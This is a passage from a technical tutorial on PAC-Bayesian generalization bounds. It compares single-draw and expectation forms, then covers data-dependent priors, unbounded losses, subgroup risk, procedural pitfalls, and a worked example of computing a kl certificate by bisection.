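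The user can also draw a set of hypotheses instead of just one. In *Uniform Generalization Bounds on Data-Dependent Hypothesis Sets via PAC-Bayesian Theory*, Dupuis, Viallard and colleagues (2024) do this with sets such as all the networks that a noisy training run passes through, and let φ measure the largest gap between true and training error in the set. The single-draw form then covers every network in the run that took place, so the user may look at the data to decide when to stop training, which a bound for the last network alone does not allow.

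For a set of at most T hypotheses, the exponential of the largest gap is at most the sum of the exponentials of the individual gaps, so the exponential moment grows by a factor of at most T compared with a single hypothesis. This adds log T to the penalty, or 9.2 for a run of 10,000 steps. The log-density ratio compares two distributions over entire runs.

### Why the single-draw form cannot cover all posteriors at once

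In the expectation form, a sample S is good if M(S) ≤ ξ/δ, and on a good sample the inequality holds for every posterior Q. Dupuis and colleagues remark that, to their knowledge, the single-draw form cannot have a similar collection of good pairs (S,h) on which the inequality holds for every posterior. A small example shows why.

Let n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, and take a hypothesis h with prior weight 0.25, training error 0.10 and true error 0.11, an ordinary gap between the two errors. When both sides of the kl bound are multiplied by n, the left side is 0.525. If the posterior also gives h a weight of 0.25, the log-density ratio is 0, the right side is 7.14, and the bound holds easily. If the posterior instead gives h a weight of 0.00025, the log-density ratio is −6.91, the right side falls to 0.235, and the bound is false.

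The same construction works for any h, because the right side tends to minus infinity as the posterior weight of h goes to 0. Every pair (S,h) therefore violates the bound for some posterior. The theorem still holds because h is rarely drawn from a posterior constructed this way, only once in 4,000 draws in the example.

The expectation form avoids this weakness because KL(Q,P) weights each log-density ratio by the hypothesis's posterior probability. Here h contributes 0.00025 × (−6.91), or about −0.002, and the sum over all hypotheses is never negative.

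### What the user may choose after seeing the data

Although no collection of good pairs works for all posteriors, we can limit the share of bad draws for all of them at once. Fix a sample and a posterior Q, and let F be the set of hypotheses at which the single-draw bound fails. On F, the density ratio dQ/dP is less than (δ/ξ) exp(φ(h,S)). Integrating over F under the prior gives

Q(F) ≤ (δ/ξ) E_P[exp(φ(h,S))] = δ M(S)/ξ.

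The right side does not contain Q, and its average over samples is exactly δ because ξ is the average of M(S). So even if an adversary chooses the worst posterior after seeing the sample, a hypothesis drawn from that posterior breaks the bound with probability at most δ.

In both forms, the user may choose the posterior after seeing the sample. Whatever the user does between seeing the sample and drawing h counts as a learning rule, and the theorem covers every such rule. In the single-draw form, the user may not change the posterior after seeing h, because the user could then pick a log-density ratio to suit the result.

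Drawing several hypotheses and keeping the one with the lowest limit also needs a correction. If the user makes k draws from Q and selects one in any way, the probability that the selected hypothesis lies in a given set is at most k times the probability that Q assigns to that set. The density ratio therefore grows by a factor of at most k, and adding log k to the penalty (2.3 for ten draws) restores the guarantee. The expectation form needs no correction when a user compares ten posteriors.

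Rivasplata and colleagues state even the expectation form for one fixed learning rule, to show that the posterior depends on the data. Apart from technical conditions on which rules are measurable, this is as strong as stating it for all posteriors at once, because a rule may pick the worst posterior on every sample. The single-draw form has to specify the rule, because the probability over draws is undefined until the rule determines Q_S.

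### When the right side is negative

As the previous section noted, the single-draw kl bound is always false when its right side is negative, and the failure probability δ already covers such draws. For n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the right side is negative when the posterior weight of h is less than 1/1,265 of its prior weight. The user can recognise this failure without knowing R(h), which is unusual.

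The user has no guarantee for a hypothesis that makes the right side negative, but can decide in advance to draw again whenever this happens. Discarding these hypotheses, whose total posterior probability is at most 1/1,265, increases the density ratio at the remaining ones by a factor of at most 1,265/1,264. This raises the log-density ratio by less than 0.001, and the right side can no longer be negative.

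With Catoni's gap function φ, the bound can hold even when its right side is negative, because φ is negative whenever the true error is far enough below the training error, which can happen by chance. For a training error of 0.10, λ = 400 and a log-density ratio of −10, his single-draw limit on the true error is 0.098, which is slightly below the training error but still possible. The bound is certain to have failed only if the limit on the true error is itself negative.

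### From the average to a single draw

Converting one form into the other loosens the bound considerably. Suppose n = 1,000, δ = 0.05, and a posterior has an average training error of 0.20 and a KL divergence of 10. The expectation form then limits the average true error to 0.280.

If the user draws one hypothesis from this posterior, Markov's inequality under Q limits the probability that R(h) ≥ t to at most 0.28/t. So the probability of drawing a hypothesis with a true error of 0.56 or more is at most one half, and the probability of drawing one that is always wrong is at most 28%. The average alone implies nothing stronger, because a posterior could put half its weight on perfect hypotheses and half on hypotheses with an error of exactly 0.56. A guarantee for 95% of draws would require t = 5.6, which is useless because the error never exceeds 1.

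The conversion is more informative when the average is small. If the average true error is at most 0.01, then at least 95% of the draws have an error below 0.20.

An earlier step in the proof gives a somewhat tighter guarantee. Before the final use of Jensen's inequality, the general theorem bounds the average of kl(r(h), R(h)) under Q. Since kl(r(h), R(h)) is never negative, Markov's inequality shows that it is at most 20 times the right side of the bound for at least 95% of the draws. For such a draw, if the hypothesis has a training error of 0.20, its true error is at most 0.605.

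The single-draw argument gives a much lower limit. On the same good samples, where M(S) ≤ ξ/0.05, at least 95% of the draws from any posterior satisfy

kl( r(h), R(h) ) ≤ (1/n) [ log (dQ/dP)(h) + log(2√n/0.05) + log 20 ].

This follows from the limit on Q(F) above, with δ = 0.05 × 0.05. For a training error of 0.20 and a log-density ratio of 10, the limit on the true error is 0.288. Here Markov's inequality applies to the exponential of the gap, so the factor of 20 enters the limit only through its logarithm.

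### From a single draw to the average

In the single-draw form, δ limits the share of draws that fail, averaged over samples. A δ of 0.05 allows 5% of the draws to fail on every sample, or every draw to fail on 5% of the samples.

If the average share of failed draws is at most δ, then by Markov's inequality the share exceeds t on at most a fraction δ/t of the samples. For δ = 0.05 and t = √0.05 ≈ 0.224, this means that on at least 77.6% of the samples, at most 22.4% of the draws fail. The manufacturer in the earlier example therefore cannot conclude from δ = 0.05 that at most 5% of the devices have a false certificate.

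For the bound to fail on at most 5% of draws, for at least 95% of samples, the user needs δ = 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. Lowering δ from 0.05 to 0.0025 raises log(1/δ) from 3.0 to 6.0, which adds 3.0/n to the right side of the kl bound. In the example with training error 0.20 and a log-density ratio of 10, the limit rises from 0.280 to 0.288. For most purposes, the much clearer guarantee is worth this small increase.

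Even then, the user does not yet have a good bound on the average true error, because the failed draws may have errors as high as 1. Averaging over the posterior gives

average true error ≤ average of the single-draw limits + share of failed draws.

The inverse of kl is concave, so the average of the limits is at most about 0.288 here, and the whole right side, which adds the share of failures, is 0.338. Lowering the permitted share of failures to 0.1% requires δ = 0.00005. The limits then rise to about 0.296, but the right side falls to 0.297, which is still worse than the 0.280 that the expectation form gives directly.

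Both forms can be correct and still give the user different information when the posterior puts a small weight on a bad hypothesis. Suppose the posterior puts 99% of its weight on h₁, which has a training error of 0.05 and a true error of 0.06, and 1% on h₂, which is always wrong. The prior gives each a weight of 0.5. For n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the kl bounds are as follows.

| Predictor | Training error | True error | Upper limit |
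|---|---|---|---|
| New draw for every input | 0.0595 | 0.0694 | 0.094 |
| h₁, kept | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.082 |
| h₂, kept | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All three limits are correct, but someone who draws one hypothesis and quotes the average limit of 0.094 for it has a 1% chance of keeping a classifier that is always wrong. The single-draw bound gives a limit of 1 in that case, because it uses the training error of the drawn hypothesis.

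The low limit for h₁ does not mean that the rest of the posterior is good, and the single-draw theorem does not guarantee a correct limit for h₂. Even if the limit for h₂ were false on every sample, the total failure probability would be only 1%, well below δ. A single-draw bound therefore gives little information about the average error unless the share of failed draws is very small.

### One number with two meanings for the Gibbs posterior

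As the previous section showed, the two forms of Catoni's bound have the same right side for the Gibbs posterior G with parameter λ, because λ r(h) plus the log-density ratio is −log Z for every h. Both forms therefore give the limit

B = ( 1 − exp( (log Z + log δ)/n ) ) / ( 1 − exp(−λ/n) ).

Catoni calls the parallel "particularly striking". His two theorems state that

Pr over S of ( E_G[R] ≤ B ) ≥ 1 − δ, and

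Pr over S and h of ( R(h) ≤ B ) ≥ 1 − δ.

B depends on the sample through Z, but for a given sample it has the same value in both statements. Even so, either statement can hold on a sample where the other does not.

In the earlier example with four hypotheses and λ = 20, B is 0.314 and the Gibbs posterior has weights of 0.865, 0.117, 0.016 and 0.002. If the true errors equal the training errors, the average true error under this posterior is 0.116, which is below B, although the fourth hypothesis has a true error above B.

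If the sample is very unrepresentative, the true errors might instead be 0.30 for the first hypothesis and 0.50 for the others. The average error is then 0.327, which exceeds B, although 86.5% of the draws have an error below B.

Since the limit is the same for every h, we can also bound how much of the Gibbs posterior has a true error above it. Replacing δ by 0.05 × 0.05 raises B to 0.464. On at least 95% of samples, at most 5% of the posterior mass has a true error above B computed this way. The increase is large because the extra log 20 is divided by λ, which is only 20 here.

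### Bounds averaged over samples

Both forms hold with high probability over the sample. Another family of results also averages over samples. Alquier calls these PAC-Bayes bounds "in expectation", which makes them easy to mistake for the expectation form, but here the expectation covers both the sample and the draw. He also likes two more distinctive names, EAC-Bayes ("expectedly approximately correct"), which Alexandre Tsybakov suggested in a talk, and MAC-Bayes ("mean approximately correct").

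Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues order the three kinds of guarantee from least to most specific. A bound averaged over samples is about the typical result of running the algorithm on a new sample. The expectation form is about the posterior learned from the sample at hand, and the single-draw form is about one hypothesis drawn from that posterior.

Catoni's Theorem 1.2.1 is a bound of the averaged kind, which has no δ because its proof skips Markov's inequality.

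*Catoni's bound averaged over samples:* for every learning rule and every λ > 0,

E_S[ E_{Q_S}[R] ] ≤ ( 1 − exp( −E_S[ λ E_{Q_S}[r] + KL(Q_S,P) ]/n ) ) / ( 1 − exp(−λ/n) ).

The choice of λ is simpler than in the other two forms. Both sides are fixed numbers and not random variables, so the inequality holds at the best λ without a grid or a union bound. When the average true error exceeds the average training error, the identity between Catoni's functions and the binary kl then gives

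kl( average training error, average true error ) ≤ (1/n) E_S[KL(Q_S,P)],

where both errors are averages over samples and draws.

In one of Catoni's numerical examples, n is 1,000, the average training error is 0.2 and the average KL divergence is 10, which gives an upper bound of 0.260. If the same values came from a single sample, with δ = 0.05, his high-probability bound would be 0.269, provided the user had guessed the best λ in advance. The kl bound would be 0.280.

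The lower number is not a better certificate, because the right side contains averages that the user cannot observe. A user might replace them with the values from the one available sample, a step Catoni called hazardous. Suppose the true error is always 0.20, while the computed limit is 0.15 on 90% of samples and 0.80 on the other 10%. The limit averages 0.215, so the averaged inequality holds, yet 90% of users get a limit below the true error.

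Catoni still sees a practical use for averaged bounds. People often replace the constants in a proven bound with smaller ones that work better in practice, and he suggests that the averaged bound indicates how much they can reduce the constants without violating the theory too much.

We can convert an averaged bound into a high-probability one with Markov's inequality, but the result is weak. If the average true error over samples and draws is at most 0.26, Markov's inequality guarantees only that the posterior's average true error is below 0.52 on at least half of the samples. The converted bound grows in proportion to 1/δ, whereas the bounds in the previous sections depend on δ only through log(1/δ).

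### Mutual information

Averaging over samples also changes which prior is best. Let Q̄ be the average of Q_S over samples, which is the distribution of the learner's output before anyone has seen the data. For any prior P, we can split the log-density ratio as

log dQ_S/dP = log dQ_S/dQ̄ + log dQ̄/dP.

Averaging over both draws and samples gives an identity that Catoni states in his introduction:

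E_S[KL(Q_S,P)] = E_S[KL(Q_S,Q̄)] + KL(Q̄,P).

The last term is never negative and is 0 only when P = Q̄. So Q̄ is the prior that minimises the average penalty, and the minimum is E_S[KL(Q_S,Q̄)]. This is the mutual information I(h;S) between the sample and the drawn hypothesis. It measures how much the learner's output depends on the sample, and is 0 if the learner ignores the data.

Using Q̄ as the prior in the simpler bound with λ/(8n), averaged over samples, gives

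average true error − average training error ≤ λ/(8n) + I(h;S)/λ.

I(h;S) is a fixed number, so we may choose λ = √(8n I(h;S)), which minimizes the right side. The right side then equals √( I(h;S)/(2n) ), which is how Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues state the classical bound of this kind.

For example, suppose a deterministic learner chooses between two hypotheses, returning the first on 99% of samples and the second on 1%. With equal prior weights, the KL divergence is log 2 = 0.693 on every sample. The ideal prior, with weights 0.99 and 0.01, lowers the average divergence to 0.056. For n = 1,000, the limit on the average gap falls from 0.019 to 0.005. The average divergence falls by 0.637, which equals KL(Q̄,P), consistent with the identity.

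Q̄ is a legitimate prior in all three kinds of bound because it does not depend on the sample, but the user cannot compute the divergence from it because it depends on the unknown data distribution. Catoni calls it "only an ideal choice" and devotes much of his monograph to localisation, a technique that takes priors depending on the unknown true errors and then uses the data to bound the resulting divergences. According to Alquier, the community missed this technique and later rediscovered it as mutual information bounds.

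The rediscovery of bounds averaged over samples began around 2016 with work by Xu and Raginsky, although Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues trace such bounds in the PAC-Bayes literature back to at least 2006. They see these bounds as a way to understand algorithms. For stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which adds Gaussian noise to each step of gradient descent, researchers have bounded the mutual information using quantities from the training process. The results show that the gap between true and training error depends on how much the gradients differ from one example to another.

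## Checking the prior, the loss and the data

Because a false certificate can look exactly like a true one, a reader judging a certificate has to know how the user built the prior, which loss the bound refers to, where the examples came from, and what the user did after first seeing the data.

### A prior that copies the posterior

Suppose the labels are tosses of a fair coin, so every hypothesis has a true error of 0.5, and suppose there are so many possible inputs that none occurs twice in a sample of 1,000. The learner memorises the sample. Its posterior is uniform over all labellings of the possible inputs that agree with the sample, so every hypothesis drawn from it has a training error of 0.

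If the user also takes this posterior as the prior, KL(Q,P) is 0, and so is the log-density ratio at every hypothesis the user might draw. With δ = 0.05, both forms of the kl bound then give 0.0071 as the upper limit on the true error, and both are false on every sample.

A legitimate prior would give equal weight to all labellings. Only one labelling in 2^1,000 agrees with the sample, so KL(Q,P) is 1,000 log 2 ≈ 693. The limit rises to 0.504, which holds and correctly shows that the learner has learned nothing.

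The basic inequality of Rivasplata and colleagues still holds when a prior P_S depends on the sample, provided that ξ is the average of exp(φ(h,S)) over samples and over hypotheses drawn from P_S. The mistake was to replace ξ with 2√n, about 63, which is an upper bound on ξ only for fixed priors. Here every hypothesis drawn from P_S has φ(h,S) = n kl(0, 0.5) = n log 2, so ξ is 2^1,000. With this ξ, the inequality gives an upper bound of 0.501 on the true error.

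### What the usual assumptions do

In the earlier proofs, the usual assumptions serve only to limit ξ. The fixed prior lets the proof swap the order of the two averages. Independent examples turn the average of an exponential of a sum into a product of n averages, and a bounded loss keeps each factor small. Without these assumptions, each new kind of prior needs its own argument, which Rivasplata and colleagues call "the cost of generality". Someone checking a certificate with a data-dependent prior should therefore look for the argument that limits ξ.

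An experiment can also check the procedure. On a problem with two classes, one replaces all labels with fair coin tosses and repeats every step, including the construction of the prior and any tuning. Every certificate below 0.5 is now false, and a valid procedure produces one with probability at most δ in each run. With δ = 0.05, a valid procedure would produce five or more such certificates in 20 runs with probability below 0.3%. An invalid procedure can still pass. For example, the test can miss dependence between the original examples, because the new labels are independent by construction.

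### Training the prior on separate examples

The simplest legitimate way to use data in the prior is to split the sample, train the prior on one part and evaluate the bound on the other. Given the first part, the prior is fixed, so the usual limit on ξ applies. Rivasplata and colleagues cite work from 2007 and 2012 by Ambroladze, Parrado-Hernández and co-authors that used such priors.

Using examples for the prior reduces n, the number left for the bound. In an earlier case with n = 60,000, a KL divergence of 5,000 and a training error of 0.10, the kl bound was 0.263. If half of the examples are used for the prior and the divergence falls to 100, the bound on the remaining 30,000 is 0.127. Using half of the examples this way tightens the bound roughly when it cuts the divergence by more than half.

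The posterior may depend on all 60,000 examples, but the training error in the bound must be computed only on the 30,000 that the prior did not use. Computing it on all 60,000 is a milder form of the memoriser's mistake, because the prior has already used half of them.

A subtler leak occurs when the user trains several priors on the first part of the data and picks the one that performs best on the second. Atbir, Cherfaoui and colleagues (2026) did this in *PAC-Bayesian Bounds on Constrained f-Entropic Risk Measures*, with three learning rates and 20 training epochs, for 60 candidate priors. Their bounds do not directly hold for the chosen prior, so they take a union bound over the candidates. This adds log 60 ≈ 4.1 to the penalty, which is small for a sample of thousands.

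### Priors that barely react to any single example

To avoid giving up examples, a user can train the prior on the whole sample, as long as no single example influences it much. Differential privacy, a concept from personal data protection, makes this condition precise. A prior is differentially private with parameter η if changing one example multiplies the probability of any set of hypotheses by at most e^η.

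For losses between 0 and 1, Rivasplata and colleagues restate a bound that Dziugaite and Roy proved in 2018.

*The kl bound with a private prior:* with probability at least 1 − δ over the sample,

kl( E_{Q_S}[r], E_{Q_S}[R] ) ≤ (1/n) [ KL(Q_S,P_S) + log(4√n/δ) + nη²/2 + η√( (n/2) log(4/δ) ) ].

The proof compares P_S with a prior learned from a second, independent sample. The usual bound holds for the second prior because that prior does not depend on S. Privacy then limits how much more often the bound can fail when the prior is learned from S. The argument also works for a single draw, using the share of draws for which the bound fails instead of whether it fails.

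For n = 60,000, δ = 0.05 and η = 0.01, the two terms with η add 6.6 to the penalty. A cruder bound, obtained by changing all n examples one after another, multiplies ξ by up to e^(nη), which adds 600. With η = 0.1, even the two terms add 336, so η has to be of order 1/√n.

No one can measure η from a single sample, because its definition covers every possible sample and every possible change to that sample. The user therefore needs a proof that the training method is private, and ordinary neural network training has no such proof.

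Let P_S be the Gibbs distribution, whose density relative to a fixed distribution is proportional to exp(−γ r(h)). This prior is private with η = 2γ/n, because changing one example changes r(h) by at most 1/n. Rivasplata and colleagues also treat it directly, taking φ(h,S) = √n (R(h) − r(h)) and bounding ξ using the stability of the Gibbs distribution when one example changes.

*Bound with an empirical Gibbs prior:* for losses between 0 and 1 and any γ > 0 fixed in advance, with probability at least 1 − δ over the sample,

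E_{Q_S}[R] ≤ E_{Q_S}[r] + (1/√n) [ KL(Q_S,P_S) + 2(1 + 2γ/√n) + log( (1 + √e)/δ ) ].

Here the user may set the posterior equal to the prior, which makes the divergence 0. For n = 60,000, δ = 0.05 and γ = √n, the margin is then 0.041. Memorising the sample now increases the margin, because γ contributes 4γ/n to it. If γ is large enough to concentrate the distribution on hypotheses that merely fit the sample, the bound becomes useless, at the latest when γ = n/4, where this term reaches 1.

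Choosing Q_S = P_S gives the smallest margin but not necessarily the lowest bound, since another posterior may have a lower training error. That posterior would have to stay close to the prior, because the divergence is divided by only √n. In this example, a divergence of 100 adds 0.41 to the margin. Both parts of the basic inequality use the same ξ, so the single-draw form follows by replacing the errors and the divergence with their values at the drawn hypothesis.

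### Priors that depend on the unknown true error

Catoni's localised priors are allowed because they do not use the sample, although they appear to. The basic version has a density proportional to exp(−β R(h)) relative to a known distribution, so it gives more weight to hypotheses with low true error. For his high-probability bounds, Catoni replaces R(h) in the exponent with a slightly curved function of it. He then bounds the unknown divergence from this prior by a computable divergence from a Gibbs distribution based on the training error.

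In his example, n is 1,000, the lowest training error is 0.2, δ is 0.01, and the empirical dimension, his measure of the model's complexity, is 10. With these values, the localised bound for the Gibbs posterior with λ = 693 is 0.332, while his bound without localisation is 0.355. He also proves a single-draw version. Still, he advises practitioners with small samples to try the simplest bounds first, because the more elaborate ones have looser constants.

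### The loss

The bounds in the previous sections need a loss between 0 and 1. For a loss between 0 and b, the user can divide by b and multiply the final limit by b. For an unbounded loss, the same calculation can give a limit below the true error, with no sign that it is wrong. Suppose a fixed hypothesis has a loss of 10,000 on one input in 10,000 and no loss otherwise. Its true error is 1, but 90% of samples of size 1,000 contain no such input. On those samples the training error is 0, and the kl bound gives a limit of 0.0071. The user has to take the range from the definition of the loss, because the largest loss in the sample can be far below the largest possible loss.

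This matters for neural networks because their usual training loss, cross-entropy, has no upper limit. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. Atbir and colleagues used a modified cross-entropy that cannot exceed 4 and rescaled it to the range from 0 to 1. A certificate of 0.1 for the rescaled loss means an average cross-entropy of at most 0.4. Since a misclassified input has a cross-entropy of at least log 2, this limits the error rate to 0.4/log 2, or 58%, not 10%. A reader should check whether a certificate limits the cross-entropy or the error rate.

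If the loss is truly unbounded, an assumption about its tails can take the place of the range. A loss is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ if, for every hypothesis h and every t, the average of exp(t(R(h) − loss)) is at most exp(σ²t²/2). For such losses, a result of Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues gives, whenever KL(Q,P) ≤ n,

E_Q[R] ≤ E_Q[r] + √( 2σ² (KL(Q,P) + log(en/δ)) / n ).

A loss between 0 and 1 satisfies the condition with σ = 1/2. With n = 1,000, KL(Q,P) = 5 and δ = 0.05, the margin for σ = 1 is 0.178, twice the margin for σ = 1/2.

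They also prove a bound that assumes only that the average squared loss is finite. It replaces log(en/δ), which is 10.9 in this example, with a term of 27.5. The bound also contains the true average of the squared loss, so the user has to know an upper limit on that average, just as the previous bound requires a known σ. The user cannot get either from the sample.

For linear regression with squared error and a Gaussian prior, Rivasplata and colleagues calculate the prior average of the exponential exactly for each sample. They therefore need neither Markov's inequality nor a δ, and their bound holds with probability one. However, its right side contains the lowest achievable true error and the eigenvalues of the true covariance matrix of the inputs. The bound is useful for analysing regression, but it gives no certificate unless the user knows or can bound these quantities.

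### The examples

Samples often violate independence because they contain copies or near-copies. Suppose a sample of 1,000 images consists of 100 photographs, each in ten slightly different crops. With a training error of 0.10, a KL divergence of 5 and δ = 0.05, the kl bound is 0.153 for n = 1,000. If the crops are practically identical, the sample contains only 100 independent examples, and the correct bound is 0.293. Frames from one video or scans of one patient cause the same problem to a lesser degree.

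Such copies also undermine a held-out prior. If crops of one photograph fall into both parts of the split, the prior has in effect been trained on some of the examples used to evaluate the bound. The user has to split by photograph, video or patient.

Data with unavoidable dependence, such as time series, need their own bound on ξ. Rivasplata and colleagues cite Alquier and Wintenberger (2012), who used a version of Hoeffding's inequality for dependent observations to choose between forecasting models.

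Catoni's bounds also allow independent examples from different distributions. The certificate then applies to the mixture of those distributions, which may differ from the distribution of cases on which the predictor is used.

Suppose 90% of the examples come from one hospital, where a classifier has an error of 0.05, and 10% from another, where it has an error of 0.40. The true error that the bound covers is 0.085. If the classifier later receives half of its cases from each hospital, its error rises to 0.225, even though the certificate was correct. A test set drawn in the original proportions would not reveal the problem either. The user needs to compare the sample with data from actual use, or ask for a guarantee that allows for different proportions.

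### Guarantees for subgroups

Atbir and colleagues provide such a guarantee in both forms. Their bounds apply to a family of risk measures that give more weight to the groups with the highest errors. The data are divided into G groups, and each group A has a reference weight w(A), for instance its share of the sample. The conditional value at risk, R_α(h), is the highest weighted error of h over all choices of weights that give each group A at most w(A)/α, where α lies between 0 and 1. The quantity r_α(h) is the same maximum calculated from the groups' training errors. Other measures in the family can also limit how far the weights diverge from the reference weights.

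In the hospital example, α = 1 leaves the weights unchanged and gives a risk of 0.085. With α = 0.5, the adversary can double the second hospital's weight to 0.2, which raises the risk to 0.12. With α = 0.1, the adversary can put all the weight on the second hospital, which raises the risk to 0.40.

*Subgroup bound for one draw:* with probability at least 1 − δ over the sample and the draw,

R_α(h) ≤ r_α(h) + √( Σ w(A) [ log₊ (dQ_S/dP)(h) + log(2G√n_A/δ) ] / (2α n_A) ),

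where the sum runs over the groups and n_A is the number of examples in group A. The expectation form has KL(Q,P) in place of log₊ (dQ_S/dP)(h) and holds for all posteriors at once.

In their proof, Atbir and colleagues apply the usual bound to each group with failure probability δ/G. No weight exceeds w(A)/α, so the adversary's weighted gap is at most 1/α times the gap under the reference weights.

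Suppose the two hospitals supply 900 and 100 examples, with training errors of 0.05 and 0.40. For a log-density ratio of 5, δ = 0.05 and α = 0.5, the limit is 0.12 + 0.156 = 0.276. The small hospital supplies a tenth of the examples but accounts for almost half of the sum under the square root.

The bound becomes useless if every example is its own group, so Atbir and colleagues prove a separate one for this case. They use Blanchard and Fleuret's argument to prove the single-draw form, then derive an expectation form from it, so the expectation form covers only one learning rule. Both forms compare r_α(h) with its average over new samples. For the conditional value at risk, that average is never above the true risk and can be below it, so a bound on the average does not necessarily bound the true risk.

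In experiments on four datasets with rare classes, the bound with one group per class was the lowest for α up to 0.3. It also produced the classifiers with the best F-scores, which combine precision and recall. The user has to choose α based on how much the proportions might change in use. Choosing the α that gives the lowest bound would always lead to α = 1, where the extra protection disappears.

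### Errors of procedure

Even with a proper prior, loss and sample, a user can invalidate the certificate by making a choice at the wrong time. Some of these errors affect only the single-draw certificate.

| What the user did after seeing the data | Expectation form | Single-draw form | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned λ in Catoni's bound | Fails | Fails | Add log(2√n) to the penalty |
| Chose the best of k priors | Fails | Fails | Add log k |
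| Stopped collecting data once the limit looked good | Fails | Fails | Add 2 log(πn/√6) |
| Kept the best of k draws | Holds | Fails | Add log k |
| Changed the posterior after the draw | Holds for the new posterior | Fails | Draw again from the new posterior |

**Tuning λ.** In the running example with a training error of 0.10, tuning λ on the data without including the factor 2√n gives a certificate of 0.142 instead of the valid 0.153. The theorem then limits the certificate's failure probability only to 63 × 0.05, which is more than 1, so there is no guarantee. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues point out the same error in two papers on unbounded losses, Hellström and Durisi (2020) and Guedj and Pujol (2021). Hellström and Durisi later corrected theirs. A reader should check that the user fixed the value or grid of λ beforehand, or that the bound holds for all λ at once.

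**Stopping at a good moment.** An ordinary bound holds for one sample size. If the user computes it after every new example and stops at the first attractive value, the probabilities of failure at the different sample sizes add up. The correction in the table, from Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues, works for any bound and adds 14.3 for n = 1,000. For the kl bound in expectation form, they cite a much better result, which holds for all sample sizes and replaces 2√n with √(π(n + 1)). For n = 1,000 this lowers the value from 63 to 56, so the bound becomes slightly tighter.

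**Keeping the best draw.** Suppose that on every sample 5% of the draws have a false limit, as δ = 0.05 allows. Then 100 independent draws include at least one with a false limit with probability 99.4%, and a user who keeps the draw with the lowest limit is likely to pick such a draw. For k draws, replacing δ by δ/k, here 0.0005, restores the guarantee. The single-draw form needs the same correction when the user trains with k random seeds, draws one network from each posterior and reports the lowest limit.

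If hypotheses are redrawn until the bound falls below a target, the number of draws k is not fixed in advance. The final hypothesis then comes from the posterior restricted to acceptable draws, so the density ratio is multiplied by one over the probability of acceptance. If one draw in 100 is acceptable, the penalty rises by log 100, or about 4.6.

**Changing the posterior after the draw.** With n = 60,000 and a Gaussian prior and posterior of equal variance, a drawn network with a training error of 0.10 and a log-density ratio of 5,000 has a limit of 0.263. If the user then moves the centre of the posterior until it is as far from the network as the centre of the prior is, the log-density ratio at the network becomes 0 and the limit falls to 0.105, although the network has not changed. The expectation form gives no such advantage, because the user has to recompute the average training error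 and the KL divergence for the new posterior. In the single-draw form, a fresh draw from the new posterior is valid as long as the user reports its result, whatever it turns out to be.

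## Computing a certificate step by step

Most of the procedural errors above come from making a choice too late, so following a fixed order helps avoid them. This example uses a neural network classifier with n = 1,000 data points and δ = 0.05. The prior and posterior are Gaussians over the network's weights, centred at v and w respectively, both with standard deviation σ = 0.05 in every direction.

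1. Fix the prior and δ. The user chooses v, σ and δ before looking at the 1,000 examples, along with λ for Catoni's bound and the order α for a Rényi bound. The centre v can be a set of random starting weights.
2. Train. The user starts with w = v and moves w by gradient descent, usually adding fresh noise to the weights at each step. Any other training method is also allowed.
3. Compute the penalty. Suppose training moves the centre by a distance of 0.2236. Then KL(Q,P) = ‖w − v‖²/(2σ²) = 0.05/0.005 = 10. For the single-draw form, the user now draws noise u, keeps the network h = w + u, and computes the log-density ratio at h.
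4. Measure the training error on the same 1,000 examples. Here it is 0.2, both on average over the posterior and for the drawn network, which makes 200 mistakes.
5. Invert the bound to obtain a limit on the true error.

With the same two centres, the divergence would be 62.5 for σ = 0.02 and 2.5 for σ = 0.1, but a larger σ usually raises the training error. Since σ belongs to the prior, trying several values requires a correction. *Tighter risk certificates for neural networks* (2020) searched over seven values between 0.005 and 0.1. A union bound over these adds log 7 ≈ 1.9 to the penalty, which would raise the kl certificate in this example from 0.280 to 0.285.

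Some users also learn a separate variance for each weight. If a weight has prior mean v and variance b₀, and posterior mean w and variance b₁, it contributes

½ ( log(b₀/b₁) + (w − v)²/b₀ + b₁/b₀ − 1 )

to the KL divergence. Small changes add up: reducing every variance by 1% in a network with a million weights costs 25, even if no mean moves.

### Inverting the binary kl

Let kl⁻¹(q,b) denote the largest p with kl(q,p) ≤ b. The kl certificate is kl⁻¹(q,b), where q is the training error and b is the right side of the bound. In the example, log(2√n/δ) = 7.143, so b = (10 + 7.143)/1,000 = 0.01714.

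*Learning Gaussian Processes by Minimizing PAC-Bayesian Generalization Bounds* (2018) explains why bisection works here. As p goes from q to 1, kl(q,p) strictly increases from 0 to infinity, so it equals b at exactly one point. The user starts with the interval from q to 1 and computes kl(q,p) at the midpoint. If the value exceeds b, the solution is in the lower half; otherwise it is in the upper half.

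| Step | Interval | Midpoint | kl(0.2, midpoint) | Half to keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 to 1 | 0.6 | 0.3348 | Lower |
| 2 | 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.0915 | Lower |
| 3 | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.0257 | Lower |
| 4 | 0.2 to 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.0070 | Upper |
| 5 | 0.25 to 0.3 | 0.275 | 0.0151 | Upper |
| 6 | 0.275 to 0.3 | 0.2875 | 0.0201 | Lower |
| 7 | 0.275 to 0.2875 | 0.28125 | 0.0175 | Lower |

After seven steps the solution lies between 0.275 and 0.28125, and after 30 steps the interval is shorter than one billionth. The solution is 0.2804. Reporting the upper end of the last interval prevents rounding from making the certificate too low. No search is needed when q = 0, where the solution is 1 − e^(−b), or when q = 1, where it is 1.

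Differentiating the equation kl(q,p) = b shows how the certificate p responds to its two inputs:

dp/db = p(1 − p)/(p − q), and dp/dq = log( p(1 − q)/(q(1 − p)) ) × dp/db.

In the example these are 2.51 and 1.11, so one more unit of KL divergence raises the certificate by about 0.0025, and one more percentage point of training error raises it by about 0.011. A change to the posterior that removes one point of training error therefore lowers the certificate if it adds less than about 4.4 units of divergence.

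García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor (2025), in *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates*, use these derivatives to train a network directly on the kl bound. They argue that a simpler formula can mislead an optimiser mainly by giving the wrong exchange rate between divergence and training error. Under the refined Pinsker formula, for instance, a one-point reduction in training error would offset only 3.4 more units of divergence in this example. Users often correct for this by multiplying the divergence by a factor found through trial and error, which here should be about 0.76.

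### Certificates for the average error

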